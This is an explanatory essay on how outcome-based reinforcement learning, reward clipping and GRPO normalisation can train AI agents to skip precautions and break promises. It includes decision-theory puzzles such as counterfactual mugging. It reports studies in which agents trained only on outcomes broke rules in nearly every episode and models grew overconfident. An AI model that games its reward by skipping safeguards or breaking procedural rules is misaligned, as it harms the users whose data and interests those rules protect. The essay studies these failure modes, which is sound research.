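# How rewarding AI agents after the outcome is known can train away good commitments

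## Judging a decision before and after its outcome is known

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well it did. Training then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Often the reward depends on the outcome, which reflects luck as well as the quality of the decision, so a reckless decision can score higher than a sensible one. This problem is worst for actions with a definite downside and an uncertain or invisible benefit, such as backing up data before a risky change, or keeping a promise after the other side has already delivered.

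### How reward changes behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the parts of the method with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, for every temperature it might read. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward in an episode. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because doing so was followed by more reward.

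Many training methods for language models belong to a family called policy gradients. Their basic update has this form:

change in the policy's parameters ∝ (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the return that followed the action. The baseline b is a reference value, which in simple versions is the average return over a batch of episodes. The difference G − b, called the advantage, is the credit the action receives. If the average return is 10, an action that led to 12 becomes more likely and an action that led to 7 becomes less likely, with each update scaled by the gap. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

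Nothing in the formula measures whether the action was wise. An action gains credit when a high return follows it, whatever produced that return.

### Outcome-based reward in language models

A language model fits this scheme directly. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the situation as the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action as the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the model itself.

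What has changed over the past few years is where the reward comes from. The first widely used chat models learned from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. Developers now also rely heavily on outcome-based reward, which they compute from what happened and not from the quality of the decision or the steps taken. In the simplest version a checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, a set-up that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes as the standard form of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. (The main alternative for present purposes is approval, in which an overseer rewards an action for how good it looks.)

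Programming tasks are usually checked with unit tests, small programs that run the agent's code and compare its results with the correct ones. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes two ways to turn test results into a reward. The first gives the fraction of tests passed, so an attempt that passes eight out of ten receives 0.8. The second rewards only a fully correct attempt, so the same attempt receives nothing. In both cases the agent cannot see the tests and receives the reward after it has finished.

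The same approach now covers much broader work. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained separate versions of its largest model in five domains, including web search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The model works on an isolated computer, uses a search engine or talks with a simulated user. A verifier then scores the outcome, and the update reinforces whatever behaviour succeeded.

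Episodes of this kind run from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions. In one software-engineering set-up cited there, agents averaged about 64 turns. The simpler methods give every token in the episode the same advantage. If the agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. A careful early step likewise receives whatever reward or penalty the whole episode receives.

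Some developers also check individual steps. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), each session receives one final outcome reward, but a separate annotator penalizes any message that contains a clear-cut procedural error. This catches a malformed command, but it would probably miss a skipped backup on a job where nothing went wrong, since whether the backup was worth making depends on how likely a failure was.

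### One decision, three marks

Suppose an agent has to alter a company's database, and 5% of such jobs destroy data worth 100. The agent can prevent the whole loss by first making a backup, which takes time and computing worth 2. If it skips the backup, it loses nothing in 95% of jobs and 100 in the other 5%, an average of 5 per job. Making a backup every time therefore saves 3 per job on average.

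Looking at the episodes one by one gives a different impression. In 95 of 100, the backup is unused and the agent is 2 worse off than if it had skipped the backup. In the other five, the agent is 98 better off.

In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six concepts of efficiency for economies in which people lack information. The concepts differ partly in the stage at which they evaluate people's welfare. Economists usually distinguish three stages. An ex ante judgement takes the standpoint of someone who has not yet observed anything about how the uncertainty will resolve. An interim judgement takes the standpoint of the agent at the moment of decision, given what the agent has observed by then. An ex post judgement comes after the outcome is known.

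In the example so far, the agent learns nothing before it decides, so the ex ante and interim judgements are the same. Suppose the agent now tries the alteration on a small sample first. In 80% of jobs the trial runs without errors, and the risk of losing data is then 1%. In the other 20% the trial produces errors, and the risk is 21%. (The overall risk is still 5%, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%.) The value of a backup now depends on whether it is judged before the trial (ex ante) or after it (interim).

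| Moment of judgement | Chance of losing the data | Gain from the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 5% | 5 − 2 = +3 |
| Interim, after a clean trial | 1% | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Interim, after errors | 21% | 21 − 2 = +19 |
| Ex post, the alteration was harmless | 0% | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Ex post, the alteration was destructive | 100% | 100 − 2 = +98 |

Suppose an agent always makes a backup, and on one job the trial is clean and the alteration is harmless. The same backup correctly scores +3 ex ante (before the trial), −1 interim (after the clean trial) and −2 ex post (once the alteration is known to be harmless).

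They differ, though, in how useful they are as guides. The agent can act on the result of the trial. If it makes a backup only after errors, it gains 19 in one job out of five, or 3.8 per job, which is more than the 3 it would gain from always making one. So the interim judgement improves the policy here, and a policy that does well at each interim moment also does well ex ante. The ex post judgement depends on information that arrives too late for any policy to use, so no agent can make backups on exactly the jobs that are going to fail.

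### Precautions and promises

The backup is a precaution, in which the agent gives something up before the uncertainty resolves to avoid or reduce a possible loss. A promise requires the agent to give something up after the uncertainty has resolved, which was worth accepting in order to be the kind of agent that keeps its promises. Both count as commitments here because they require a sacrifice that is good when judged beforehand but can look wasteful once the outcome is known.

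The standard example of a promise comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers her a great reward if she takes him home. He has no money on him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. A blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. Had he been trustworthy, she would have driven him home.

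Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him the ride, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man knows that he never acts against his own interest, and that paying will be against his interest when the time comes. A different disposition would help him. On the theory of self-interest that Parfit is examining, it would be irrational for the man to pay but rational for him to turn himself into someone who pays.

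Later writers call the problem Parfit's hitchhiker and give it higher stakes. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the traveller is dying, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Assume that she also misjudges honest travellers 1% of the time. A traveller who will pay then expects to lose $10,990, mostly because she might wrongly leave him behind. A traveller who falsely promises to pay expects to lose $990,000. Ex ante, being a traveller who will pay is therefore worth $979,010 more than being one who won't.

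Once the traveller reaches the city, he is safe, nothing he does can undo the rescue, and paying would cost him $1,000. Under two leading theories of rational choice, he should keep the money. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it will bring about, and paying would only lose him money. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news of it would be. For someone already in the city, the news that he had paid would be bad, because it would mean he was $1,000 poorer. A traveller who follows either theory and can foresee that he will not pay cannot honestly say that he will. *Functional Decision Theory* defends a rival view, under which he should pay.

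The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes an agent that gives something up at a later time to obtain something at an earlier time. Because of this reversal, promises run into trouble for a different reason than precautions do. When the agent decides on a backup with no trial run to go by, the ex ante and interim judgements both favour it, and the ex post judgement goes against it only in the episodes where nothing went wrong. An observer who counts enough jobs will see the backup's benefit in the five episodes where something did. When the traveller stands at the cash machine, the interim and ex post judgements always go against paying. Someone who watched a thousand rescued travellers from the moment they reached the city would see a thousand payments and no benefits, because the benefit came earlier, from a driver who responded to what the traveller was going to do.

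The driver makes this a policy-dependent environment, meaning that its rewards or events depend on the agent's policy as a whole. The database example isn't policy-dependent, because the database is equally likely to fail whether or not the agent tends to make backups.

### When late reward does harm

Late reward is not harmful in itself. Over 100 jobs, skipping the backup saves 2 on each of 95 jobs, or 190 in total, and loses an extra 98 on each of the other five, or 490 in total. The ex post marks are misleading individually but right on average, and a policy-gradient update, which weights each episode by its advantage, follows the average if it has enough episodes. Problems arise when the marks are not right on average or training does not follow the average. Losses may be so rare that training hardly ever includes them, or the method may rescale rewards so that a catastrophe counts for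 little more than a small saving. The benefit of a commitment may also lie in a situation that did not occur. In the thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, an agent must pay after losing a coin toss, and had it won, it would have received a prize only if it was an agent that pays when it loses. Developers may train a model to imitate only the attempts that turned out well, which teaches it to copy lucky gambles as well as good decisions. People or models that assign rewards may also show outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision higher when it happened to turn out well.

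## Precautions against rare losses

As long as training follows the average reward over many episodes, it should teach an agent to make the backup, which lowers the reward by 2 but prevents an average loss of 5. Whether it does depends on how often training includes the losses and how the reward counts them. Several common practices weaken this lesson or teach the agent to skip the backup.

### Why averaging normally works

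Suppose an agent makes the backup in half of its jobs. Its average return is −3.5, halfway between −2 with a backup and −5 without, and training uses this as the baseline. Each backup then has an advantage of +1.5. Skipping the backup has an advantage of +3.5 in the 95% of jobs where nothing goes wrong, so training usually reinforces skipping more than making the backup. In the other 5%, skipping has an advantage of −96.5. The average advantage of skipping is 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 96.5 = −1.5, so the agent gradually learns to make backups.

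This holds wherever the agent starts. Let p be the probability of making a backup, and let the policy have a single parameter, the log-odds of p. The expected update is then proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average return with a backup − average return without) = 3p(1 − p)

which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The baseline cancels out. More generally, a precaution that costs c and prevents a loss L of probability q gets a positive expected update exactly when qL is greater than c. That is also the test of whether the precaution is worthwhile ex ante.

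*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) states that the update is an unbiased estimate of the direction that improves expected reward if outcomes come from their true distribution and the baseline depends only on what the agent has observed so far. For the backup, this means that training must include data losses about as often as they really happen, and enough of them for their average effect to show. The reward must count each loss in full. The agent must also choose before the outcome is settled, so that each choice leads to losses as often as it really would.

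A promise cannot meet the timing requirement, because the benefit comes before the agent has to keep the promise. A precaution usually does, but training can accidentally undermine this. If the agent trains repeatedly on the same 1,000 jobs, and the same 50 always end in data loss, it can memorize those 50 and make backups only for them. It would then score perfectly in training without learning when a new job calls for a backup.

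### When losses are too rare to sample

If an unprotected job instead has a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, the expected loss is still 5 and the backup is worth exactly as much as before. But a batch of 500 unprotected episodes has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing no loss at all. Skipping the backup looks better by 2 per job in those batches, while the backup looks better by about 10.7 per job on average in the other 39%. Across all batches, the backup still has an average advantage of 3 per job, but an agent needs about 3,000 unprotected episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss.

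With small steps and a long enough run, training follows that average. With large steps, an early run without losses can teach the agent to skip backups, and training then corrects the mistake slowly. If the agent's probability of making a backup falls from 50% to 1%, the expected update 3p(1 − p) shrinks from 0.75 to 0.03, so the correction is about 25 times slower than at the start. Limiting how far any one batch can move the policy could also do harm. A batch with a loss of 5,000 might then move the policy little more than a batch without one, and the 61% of batches without a loss would outweigh the 39% with one. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Bereket and Leskovec tested one widely used limit, which caps the change in an action's probability, and found no systematic bias, but their rewards did not include losses this rare and this large.

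Researchers have encountered the sampling problem in several forms. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, say that catastrophic risk is hard to learn about because there are so few observations in the far tail. They estimate the tail with a statistical model of extreme events, which did better in their numerical experiments than relying on the observed losses alone. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, studied rare gains, using an agent that must find a cooperative partner. The rarer the significant events, the less gradient information the agent received and the harder it was to find a good policy. The problem also affects testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary random sampling, which it says was used in perhaps 99% of the reinforcement-learning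 literature of the time, cannot provide guarantees about highly reliable systems because their failures are so rare.

### Learners that avoid or forget bad experience

The discussion so far has ignored how an agent's choices affect the quality of its evidence. An agent that stops taking an action also stops learning about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called one consequence the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats what has worked will drop an option that happens to do badly at first, so it never gets the experience that would correct its opinion. It keeps trying an option that happens to do well at first, and so learns that option's true value.

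Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias persists even when the learner samples an option less often instead of abandoning it. In his example, the payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and one more if it is negative. Ten more samples dilute early luck much more than one does, so a first average of +1 leads to an expected final average of 1/6, while a first average of −1 leads to −2/3. Across all learners, the final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of them underestimate the option.

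This can work for or against a precaution, depending on whether the reward records the rare event as a loss from skipping the precaution or a gain from taking it. In the database example, skipping the backup is the variable option. An agent that loses 100 early on will avoid skipping, which is the right policy anyway. The opposite can happen with a security scan that costs 2 and finds a fault worth 100 in 5% of jobs, if the reward counts the find as a gain and leaves out undetected faults. The scan is worth +3 on average, just like the backup, but it is now the variable option. An agent that tries ten scans has a 60% chance of finding nothing. It will then estimate the value of a scan at −2, and if it stops scanning, it will never learn otherwise.

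Denrell and March found that learners take more risks when they recall experience less reliably, because bad results no longer keep them away from the options that produced them. Here, taking more risks means skipping backups, so forgetting is harmful. An agent that almost always takes a precaution also produces few examples of what happens without it. If it makes backups 99% of the time, it skips about five in a batch of 500, and even at the original 5% risk there is a 77% chance that none of the five ends in a loss. Most new batches therefore contain only backups that lower the reward by 2 and skips that don't lower it at all.

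*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) found that deep Q-networks can return to catastrophic mistakes they had learned to avoid. These agents estimate the value of each action with a neural network and train on a store of recent experience. Once an agent learned to avoid a catastrophe, new experience gradually pushed the old catastrophes out of the store, and the network's estimates drifted until the agent made the same mistake again. Larger penalties did not solve the problem, because they disappeared from the store along with the episodes in which they occurred. The agents failed in this way even on a toy problem with one dimension and two actions.

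*Trial without Error* (2017) reports similar behaviour in a different kind of agent. A human overseer at first blocked every catastrophic action, and training then switched to penalties alone. The agent mostly avoided catastrophes but kept causing them at a low rate. In a standard agent that had already mastered the video game Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 30%. These networks are small by current standards, and large language models may not forget at the same rate. But for them too, fresh data from a careful agent contains little evidence that care is needed.

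#### The same pattern in people and language models

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, gives backing up a hard drive as an example of a decision people must make without a summary of the possible outcomes and their odds. People who learn the odds from experience tend to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. According to Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, people who read a description of a rare risk are at first too sensitive to it, but feedback reverses this bias until most behave as if "it won't happen to me".

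Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, explained the low use of seat belts in the 1970s in terms that apply almost word for word to outcome-based reward. They estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip therefore rewarded drivers who had left the belt off and punished those who had worn it. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, the chance of at least one disabling injury rises to about a third. When the researchers gave people the single-trip figures, 10% expected to change their use of seat belts. Of those who received the lifetime figures, 39% expected to use them more. (These were stated intentions, and the researchers did not observe anyone driving.)

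The same paper describes a farm-management game that held the expected loss constant, as the two database examples do. Insurance always cost $500. When players faced a 25% chance of losing $1,980, 73% bought it. Only 33% bought it against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm.

People who know the odds of a rare loss may still neglect it once they start getting feedback. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) fully described two options to groups of four people, who then chose between them 60 times. The reckless option gained 1 point with probability 98% and otherwise lost 60, an average of −0.22. The responsible option gave 0 for certain if everyone in the group chose it. People chose the reckless option about 91% of the time. This overstates individual carelessness, because one reckless player exposed the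 others to the same 2% risk, so being responsible when others were not was the worse choice. The same paper gives a field example without this complication. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for radios with detachable panels to deter thieves, but after two weeks most had stopped detaching the panels.

Plonsky and colleagues' explanation is that people rely on small samples of past experience, which usually leave out the rare event. Language models can do something cruder and choose whichever option paid more in the previous round. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose 100 times between a safe payoff of 0 and a gamble that paid 1 with probability 90% and otherwise lost 10, for an average of −0.1. Depending on the model and how it received the history,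 the models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 81% to 98% of the time. They took the gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds, compared with 71% for people. They mostly avoided it immediately after a large loss, but almost entirely returned to it one round later.

These models are old and small, and they learned from the text of the conversation while their parameters stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show what training does to a policy. It does suggest that a precaution could also disappear during deployment. An agent that keeps a record of its past jobs could learn from that record to stop making backups, even if training had taught it to make them.

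### Clipped rewards

More data can make up for the scarcity of losses, but it can't correct a reward that understates them. Suppose developers clip rewards at −10, so that any worse result counts as −10. They might do this because extreme values make training unstable. The average measured loss from skipping the backup then falls from 5 to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the 2 lost by making the backup. The policy gradient now correctly maximizes the clipped reward, so the agent learns to skip the backup.

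The smallest safe clipping limit is the reward given up by taking the precaution, divided by the probability of the loss. For a 5% risk, that is 2 / 0.05 = 40, so clipping at −50 would not change the decision even though it halves the recorded loss. For the 0.1% risk, the limit is 2,000. The rarer the loss, the higher the limit has to be, and the more likely an engineer is to mistake the loss for a fault in the data.

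*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) aims to stabilize training by treating extreme rewards as outliers and limiting their influence with a smooth cap. It reports better results in mathematical reasoning, summarizing long documents and tool use. The cap reduces error when the extreme values come from a malfunctioning grader, but when they come from a deleted database, it weakens the only evidence in favour of making a backup.

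### Rewards scaled within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, includes a subtler form of rescaling. The agent attempts the same task several times. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting a baseline, the group's average reward, and then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this division, unlike subtracting a baseline, changes the expected direction of the update. Developers still do it because it often improves training.

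In the original database example, with its 5% risk of losing 100, the change is enough to reverse what the agent learns. The table covers a group of 16 episodes in which the agent makes the backup in eight and skips it in eight, with each job's outcome independent of the others. It gives the average advantage of the eight unprotected episodes for each possible number of losses.

| Losses among the eight unprotected episodes | Probability | Average advantage of skipping, before division | Standard deviation | Average advantage of skipping, after division |
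|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 27.9% | −5.25 | 24.0 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 5.1% | −11.50 | 32.7 | −0.35 |
| 3 or more | 0.6% | about −18 | about 39 | about −0.47 |
| Average over all groups | | −1.50 | | +0.58 |

Before advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, skipping the backup has an average advantage of −1.5, which correctly discourages it. After the division, the average is +0.58, which encourages it. Two-thirds of the groups have no losses, so their rewards differ only by the small penalty for making the backup. Their standard deviation is 1, and the division leaves the gain from skipping unchanged. The remaining third discourage skipping only weakly, because a loss raises the standard deviation. In a group with one loss it is 24, so the signal against skipping is divided by 24.

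More data does not help, since additional groups only make the estimate of +0.58 more precise. The problem also persists as the policy changes. If only one of the 16 episodes is unprotected, its advantage is +3.87 when it saves 2 and −3.87 when it loses 100. (Li and colleagues prove that no advantage in a group of G episodes can exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 episodes.) The loss of 100 therefore counts exactly as much as the saving of 2, but happens one-nineteenth as often. If 15 of the 16 are unprotected, the one episode with a backup has an average advantage of about −1.7. Training therefore favours skipping the backup both when most episodes include one and when most do not.

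Larger groups help when the episodes are independent. *SocialRL* (2026) derives that the bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/G. In the example, with half of the episodes protected, the average advantage of skipping turns negative once the group has roughly 100 episodes. For the 0.1% risk of losing 5,000, the group would need thousands. No group is large enough if the alteration is either harmless in every episode or harmful in every episode, for instance because all the attempts work on copies of the same fragile database. Skipping then has an advantage of +1 in the 95% of groups where the alteration is harmless and −1 in the other 5%, an average of +0.9. This average doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so the agent would learn to make backups only if failure were more likely than not.

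This calculation describes a very simple agent, but published analyses have found the same bias. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three actions in which the expected update no longer points in the direction that improves average reward. That example requires rewards with more than two values. With pass-or-fail rewards the update still points in the right direction, which may be why the problem attracted little attention while GRPO was mainly used for mathematics.

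The closest match to the backup example is an experiment by Bereket and Leskovec, who trained models to predict the probability of events with random outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what actually happened. If an event happens 80% of the time, a model that predicts 99% scores slightly better than one that predicts 80% when the event happens, and much worse when it doesn't, so overconfidence resembles skipping a backup. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove predictions to the most extreme values available, and the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced the gap to 0.002. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments, and the gap was 0.29 with the division and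 0.04 without it.

The paper's explanation, also given in the table, is that as the model becomes more confident, the groups in which it turns out wrong have a larger spread than those in which it turns out right, so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalty for being wrong. Accuracy was nearly identical with and without the division, so a developer who checked only how often the model picked the likelier answer would have missed the problem.

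*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division because it acts as an adaptive step size, with smaller steps on prompts where rewards vary widely. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) accepts this argument for reasoning benchmarks but finds that it fails when a tiny additional reward supplies most of the variation within a group. The problem is worst when every attempt at the main task has failed. The backup example is similar because in most groups, the only variation comes from the slightly lower reward for taking the precaution.

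Developers can leave the division out, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, but this makes updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). That drawback may be small. In a test on open-ended tasks, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) replaced the division with a fixed scaling factor, and the model improved faster and reached higher rewards. The argument for leaving the division out is strong when rewards include rare, large losses.

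### Losses that the reward leaves out

A clipped reward counts part of a loss, but many rewards count none of it because the final check doesn't cover the harm. If the check on the database job covers only whether the alteration succeeded, and the reward still deducts 2 for making a backup, the agent's return is −2 with a backup and 0 without one. Training then teaches the agent to skip the backup, even when the averaging is accurate.

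In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied this with agents meant to act for people in the real world, such as by phoning a bank about a billing dispute. Such an agent should complete the bank's authentication and call only during business hours, but it may be able to resolve the dispute without doing either. They built system-administration and customer-service tasks with similar rules, which required agents to check a precondition before acting, read a file before changing it, and not repeat a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

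The researchers then added a simple program that checked each action as it happened and penalized any that broke a rule, while keeping the reward for completing the task. They also rewarded following the rules and began training with a few scripted demonstrations of how to do so. Nearly all episodes were then free of violations, and task success remained high. The result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the text reports five seeds (repeats with different random choices), but the figure's heading gives three.

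A second test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real commands into a computer and can do damage such as deleting a database. The model was Qwen3-4B, again with five seeds. Agents trained only on outcomes averaged 3.71 violations per episode, while those trained with the penalty averaged 0.66. The agents trained with the penalty also took more productive actions, about 13 per episode compared with about 4, so they had not become passive.

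However, these agents usually failed at the task. They succeeded 12% of the time with outcomes alone and 10% with the penalty, a difference well within random variation. The test shows that the penalty reduces harm in a model that usually fails anyway, but not whether it would also do so in a capable model that had learned which shortcuts lead to success. The first set of tasks is better evidence on that point because the agents there did succeed, but the researchers designed those tasks and their rules themselves.

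Li and Shi's other experiments show that the remedy works only in narrow conditions. In theorem proving, a model that received only penalties stopped attempting proofs, the easiest way to avoid errors, and its success rate fell to zero with every seed. In airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting also led to inaction. When the model judged its own compliance, it caught every violation but also flagged about 6% of acceptable actions, and using those judgments as a reward taught it nothing useful.

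One task required the agent to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. Otherwise, the write silently failed. The agent never tried this on its own, so rewards had nothing to reinforce, and every method based on reward alone scored zero. A single demonstration solved the problem. Reward alone could also fail to teach any other precaution that an agent never tries on its own.

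#### Do earlier precautions survive later training?

*RLVP* suggests that an agent will not learn a precaution from outcome-based reward if the reward does not count the precaution's benefit. A developer might instead train for caution first and for results afterwards. Plaut (2026) tested this order in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* and found that caution mostly survived.

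Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and their results. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry a risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. One model guessed the dose before safety training but asked the user afterward. The study covered four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each with three seeds, and scored safety and helpfulness separately. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, so the second stage of training, like the outcome reward in *RLVP*, took no account of harm.

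Measured against models trained on helpfulness alone, an average of 84% of the safety gained in the first stage remained after the second. Individual models ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%. Caution was much more durable than helpfulness. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning from outcomes. Plaut used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on a fixed collection of better and worse responses, so the agent does not discover through trial and error that a shortcut is rewarded. The choice of training pairs may also have helped preserve the precautions. Plaut kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. An agent that stops to offer the user clear options typically scores 2 for helpfulness, and one that goes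 ahead unsafely scores 3. Pairs comparing these two responses would therefore usually have been left out, and the second stage would seldom have penalized the agent for asking.

Plaut does not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, and he cites several earlier studies in which further training eroded safety, though mostly in models that refuse harmful requests. The two 2026 studies are compatible, because agents in *RLVP* could save effort by breaking rules and had many chances to discover this, while little in the second stage of Plaut's experiment favoured dropping the precautions. If a precaution takes effort in every episode, and the reward penalizes that effort but never credits the benefit, the pressure to drop the precaution is much stronger than any Plaut's models faced.

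## Counterfactual mugging and the choice of viewpoint

Taking a precaution benefits the agent in some episodes, so enough data and an accurate reward can show that it is worthwhile. Some promises, however, never benefit the agent in the episodes where it keeps them. The clearest example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong.

A predictor called Omega, which never lies and can reliably predict what you would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear about this arrangement after the coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

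Before you know how the coin landed, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you $100. Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying anyway. Omega will never return, so you have no reputation to protect. You did not know about the deal in advance, so you could not have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing. Nesov also asks the reader to assume that the coin was deterministic, so heads was never going to happen.

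In Parfit's hitchhiker, an observer who follows the whole trip sees a $1,000 payment and a life saved. In counterfactual mugging, an observer who follows the whole episode sees only the loss of $100. The agent receives the $10,000 in other episodes, where it pays nothing.

The predictor does not have to be perfect for paying to be better on average. If it is right with probability r about both payers and refusers, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%.

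The problem can also arise without a supernatural being. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an equivalent card game in *Embedded Agency*. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, while Bob does best by stating his true belief. If Alice has a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. A company follows this better policy when it refuses to comment on any takeover rumour, even a false one it could easily deny.

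### The case for following the best policy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one solution, called policy selection. The agent compares policies, each of which gives an action for every possible observation, and then follows the best one. This approach is updateless because the agent chooses its policy before updating on what it observes.

An updateless agent still uses information to determine which part of its policy applies. In the database example, it would wait for the result of the trial run before deciding on a backup. The two approaches usually recommend the same action, but they differ in policy-dependent environments such as Omega's game.

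*Functional Decision Theory* defends this kind of choice using closely related problems. One argument is that someone who knew about Omega's offer before the toss would sign a contract that forced them to pay, and should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on it. If signing is rational, the argument goes, so is predictably acting as if one had signed, which also saves the cost of the contract. A second argument is that people disposed to pay end up richer on average. A third is that a correct theory of choice should recommend its own use, whereas causal decision theory recommends that its followers replace it before they face future problems of this kind.

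Some causal decision theorists accept that last consequence and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational. Researchers have also not fully established that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule. This was still a conjecture in 2024, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results for several versions of updateless choice.

A symmetrical version of the game makes refusing harder to defend. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way. Someone who refuses, reasoning that the payment cannot affect what they would have done had the coin landed the other way, gets nothing. They would have received the money in the actual world, so they can't dismiss it as a prize in a world that never happened. This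 does not settle the original problem, where you pay only if the coin lands one way and benefit only if it lands the other.

### The case for updating

A person who has seen tails knows that they can no longer get the $10,000. Payers do better on average only if the average includes heads, and the two sides disagree about whether heads should still count. According to the LessWrong Wiki's entry *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing to pay.

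Defenders of updating can accept all the arithmetic and agree that it would have been rational to sign a contract before the toss, but point out that nobody signed one. Parfit made the same distinction between becoming someone who pays and actually paying.

The comments on Nesov's post include a more familiar case. A sweepstakes company comes to your house with the last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so a friend buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would repay the friend. Other commenters replied that repaying maintains the friendship and encourages similar favours, and that someone who updates counts those benefits too. Intuitions about everyday promises may therefore be a poor guide to a case with no future benefits.

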